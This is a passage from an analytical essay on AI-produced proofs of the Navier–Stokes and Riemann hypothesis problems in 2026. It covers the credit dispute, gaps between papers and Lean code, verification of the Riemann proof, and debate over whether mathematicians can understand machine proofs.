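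Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called OpenAI's paper "terribly written", but he had been competing with the company to solve the same problem. He was working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they used AI tools including OpenAI's chatbot. Their approach built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed solutions that blow up under an outside force. OpenAI says it began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster believes the company, or its agents, knew much more than that about his approach. He also says OpenAI offered to make him an author if he dropped Alpöge.

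OpenAI denies having used the pair's prompts or proofs, and Buckmaster calls his evidence circumstantial. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. The article presents this as a sign that the allegation had some basis, but a company might make the same offer to end an embarrassing argument. Verifying the result can't settle the dispute, as with the phage enzymes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute affects whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished work.

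### A paper that claims more than its code

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. Their paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), focuses on Lemma 8.6, where OpenAI's paper claims a stronger inequality than the one proved in the code it cites. The team concludes that the successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

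Their finding does not overturn the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians have one argument that a computer has checked and another that people can try to read. Someone who studies the paper for months to learn why fluids can blow up may be studying an argument with a gap, and the Lean certificate would not reveal it.

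OpenAI released 722 more papers in October, and in some of them the gap between paper and code is even larger. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper, for example, says it proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A sign error has since led OpenAI to withdraw three papers that had no Lean code.

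Later that month, OpenAI announced results on three more problems. It published proofs for two of them, but not its 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. Outsiders cannot verify or understand it until it is published.

Some of Lean's strongest supporters have become uneasy about the pace of formalisation. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large effort but fear that formalising everything as quickly as possible would do "lasting damage".

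### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the function

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

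The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let Λ(*n*) be log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(*n*) for all *n* up to *x* is close to *x*. Each zero with real part *β* adds a wave to the error, with a height that grows like *x* to the power *β*. At *x* = 10²⁰, leaving aside constant factors, a zero with real part ½ contributes a wave of about 10¹⁰, while one with real part 0.6 would contribute about 10¹². If Riemann's conjecture is true, there are no such larger waves.

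Alpöge's announcement was four pages long and did not include the proof, which was a separate library of Lean code with 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he had completed the proof late on the previous Sunday. The proof came out in the same week as Anthropic's stock market debut, and Alpöge wrote that the "obvious cynical view" of this timing was false.

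Computers had checked the proof by the next day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said that they had "full confidence" in it. They went through Buzzard's four questions:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof, so he couldn't have made it easier for himself.
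- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance of an error at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. It is hard to think of another mathematical result that so many independent programs have checked so quickly. But Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understood the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" about the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

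The Clay Institute has been more cautious about its prize. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a suitable publication and then gain general acceptance among mathematicians over at least two years. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era". On 2 December, NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) reported that the institute was still discussing the matter.

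### The step that Alpöge credits to Claude

Alpöge says that Claude amazed him dozens of times, but he describes only one idea in any detail. That idea adapts a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a version of Riemann's problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians had already solved that version, but Stepanov's method was much more elementary.

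Stepanov needed to show that a certain equation doesn't have too many solutions. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counting a root that occurs *m* times as *m* roots. Suppose someone constructs a polynomial that has each of the equation's *N* solutions as a root *m* times over. Then *mN* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*. A polynomial of degree 200 with each solution as a single root shows only that there are at most 200 solutions, but one of degree 1,050 with each as a tenfold root shows that there are at most 105. The method works well if one can raise *m*, called the multiplicity, without raising the degree too much.

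To confirm that a root occurs ten times, mathematicians differentiate the polynomial repeatedly and check that the derivatives are also zero at that root. The method fails for ordinary primes at this step because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. But a whole number can be divisible by a high power of a prime. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 7¹⁰ must be at least 282,475,249, so proving that it is smaller gives a contradiction. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this conflict between divisibility and size as one of the central ideas of the new proof.

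To get the effect of multiplicity, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts. A theta function is a highly symmetrical infinite sum, such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, in which the exponents are square numbers. A theta lift uses such a function to turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge says that each lift in the proof imitates one more degree of multiplicity, so a chain of lifts imitates a high multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum of Λ(*n*) up to *X*, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Presumably Alpöge was shocked because the length of the chain grows with the problem.

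Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" The multiplicity also grows roughly like the square root of the size of the problem in Stepanov's original setting, which may be why the answer seemed inevitable to Alpöge afterwards. Boden's definition of creativity includes such ideas because they surprise people and then seem to fit.

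This account comes from an Anthropic employee describing his employer's product. The Lean checks confirm the theorem but not who had which idea. Alpöge does give himself considerable credit, saying he chose the general approach and guided Claude to the right setting. He also acknowledges that OpenAI's published work helped, because he recognised one argument in it as a version of Stepanov's without multiplicity. But Claude compiled the timeline in his announcement, and Alpöge admits he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense for the parts he knows least about. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can omit decisive influences, so the timeline is weak evidence of how Claude arrived at the idea.

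Alpöge's admiration may also come partly from not fully understanding the proof. He says he has little mastery of the area these theta lifts belong to, and that he was out of his element once the proof depended on them. A specialist in theta lifts might find the long chain even more impressive than he did, or might see it as the natural thing to try. Until specialists give their assessment, his awe shows that Claude went beyond what he knew, but not necessarily beyond what they knew.

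### From 17 million lines to six pages

News reports gave the length of the proof as anything from a few pages to more than 250,000, mostly because they were describing different documents. The largest figure comes from a footnote in which Alpöge says he generated a version in ordinary prose for his own amusement. He found that its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. At that length, each page would cover about 70 lines of code, so the version must have been close to a line-by-line translation. He didn't publish it, and International Business Times says he later apologised for a joke about the figure, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of the argument's length.

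Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, started writing a guide at once. He posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof by 99.6%, to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the short version proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it. Sernau's team also published an edition of about 300,000 lines, which they describe as the readable one.

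| Text | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's announcement | 4 pages | Remarks and a rough timeline |
| Original Lean proof | About 17 million lines | The whole proof |
| Alpöge's unpublished prose version | Over 250,000 pages, by his account | Apparently the whole proof |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | An outline that relies on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Shortened Lean proof | About 76,000 or 300,000 lines | The whole proof |
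| Two reconstructions in ordinary language | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | Detailed accounts that nobody has fully reviewed |
| Holtz's paper | 6 pages | A criterion whose main condition it doesn't prove |

Rubinstein wanted an account that an analytic number theorist could read without knowing Lean. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which he proves from published results, and an inequality he calls (M), which limits the size of a weighted sum over prime powers. He reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in classical language rather than proving it, and says which parts he takes from the Lean code. If he has translated the code correctly, a computer has already verified the hypotheses, but a reader of the guide has to take them on trust. Hansen's study of the Navier–Stokes paper shows why the translation needs checking too.

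On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes in detail. Like Rubinstein, Holtz starts with a weighted sum of Λ(*n*). Her sum picks out inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. In the system of numbers *a* + *bi*, for example, 7 is inert, but 5 is not, since it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*).

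She then takes the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and multiplies its value at *j*⁴ by 4*j*³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the total behaves like an average over all numbers. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if, for every positive *ε*, this total never exceeds an upper bound that grows like *T*^(2+*ε*), where *T* measures how far the average runs. A zero with a real part other than ½ would produce waves that eventually exceeded the bound. She doesn't need a lower bound, because the waves go up as well as down.

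Holtz clearly explains why the inequality implies the hypothesis, but she doesn't show why the inequality holds. Mathematicians already had many conditions that would imply the Riemann hypothesis. In 1984, for instance, Guy Robin showed that it is equivalent to a simple-looking inequality about the divisors of whole numbers, which nobody could prove. Holtz's condition differs because the Lean proof establishes it, using the chain of theta lifts. MeteoWeb presents her paper, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT, as the logical heart of the discovery, but the part that people failed to prove for 167 years is still only in the code.

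### Whether people are learning from the proofs

Maynard told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem "wasn't about only answering this problem", but about the human understanding behind it. He and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement in September about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had made a similar point in March, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. He said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. On that view, a proof loses most of its value if no one can find the new idea in it.

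Optimists can point to how much happened in the twelve days after Alpöge's announcement. By comparison, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in about 70 pages in 2002 and 2003, and several teams of experts needed around three years to check it and write it out in full. Root.cz takes how quickly the Riemann proof was shortened as a sign that AI can not only find results but also simplify proofs and reveal connections.

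Some of this activity doesn't require understanding the proof. Pintz (2026), in *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, refers to the "Lean verified RH" in deriving a result about related functions. But he uses only the fact that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians have been working out its consequences for over a century. Axiom's announcement on 29 November is more relevant because the company said it had extended the method itself to another family of zeta functions, which would make the method a transferable principle. The extension still depends on three results from outside Lean, and people have to confirm that Axiom stated them correctly. Even if it did, an AI system's ability to reuse a method doesn't show that people could reuse it.

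A smaller result from the summer is better evidence that people can come to understand machine proofs. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument and wrote a concise note for experts. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) show that in September a mathematician named Lamzouri posted a new proof that more than two-thirds of the zeros have real part ½ and are simple, meaning they are not repeated roots. In October, another paper raised the figure to 67.35%. A different proof and then an improvement are good signs of understanding, and both came within about two months. But Claude's argument was short enough to restate in a note, and nobody has done this for the whole November proof.

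### Bad writing and new ideas

The complaints about the Navier–Stokes paper mainly concern how it is written. Gómez-Serrano wanted to know which parts were routine, something any competent author would have explained. Buckmaster said that his own paper with Alpöge was rushed and heavily influenced by AI, but that its introduction at least contained the key ideas. If OpenAI's agents took a similar approach, as Buckmaster suspects, experts would already know much of it and would mostly need a better explanation.

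The Riemann proof was far longer than it had to be, since Sernau's team removed 99.6% of it in five days. But the number of lines is a poor measure of how many new ideas a proof contains. Alpöge's code relies directly only on Mathlib, so Claude had to write formal proofs of any published results it needed that Mathlib lacked. Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length the "de Bruijn factor". Nobody can calculate it for the Riemann hypothesis yet, because there is no complete human proof. The compact version is a quarter as long as the readable one, so making a proof shorter doesn't always make it clearer.

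What remains is probably hard to understand for more than one reason. The Lean proof includes every step, but nothing marks the few that matter, whereas Perelman's papers were difficult because he compressed new ideas into very little space. The proof also combines areas of number theory that few people know equally well, so most readers would struggle with some part of even a well-written account. And some of it may be new, including the growing chain of theta lifts. That part may have no short explanation, but it's much too early to conclude that.

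Specialists in each area could find out by trying to prove Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses without looking at the code. If they can prove one in an afternoon, it was hard to follow only because of how Claude wrote it or because the reader lacked the background. Mathematicians should look for new ideas in the ones the specialists can't prove. The specialists would also have to confirm that each hypothesis matches the code, since a translation error could make an easy step look deep or an impossible one look only difficult.

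Thurston knew from experience that unreadable proofs can harm a field. In his 1994 essay, he recalled that when he was young he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He wrote the proofs in a dense style that few people could follow, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they thought he was finishing it. He came to regret this. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought about them, and many others began working on them too.
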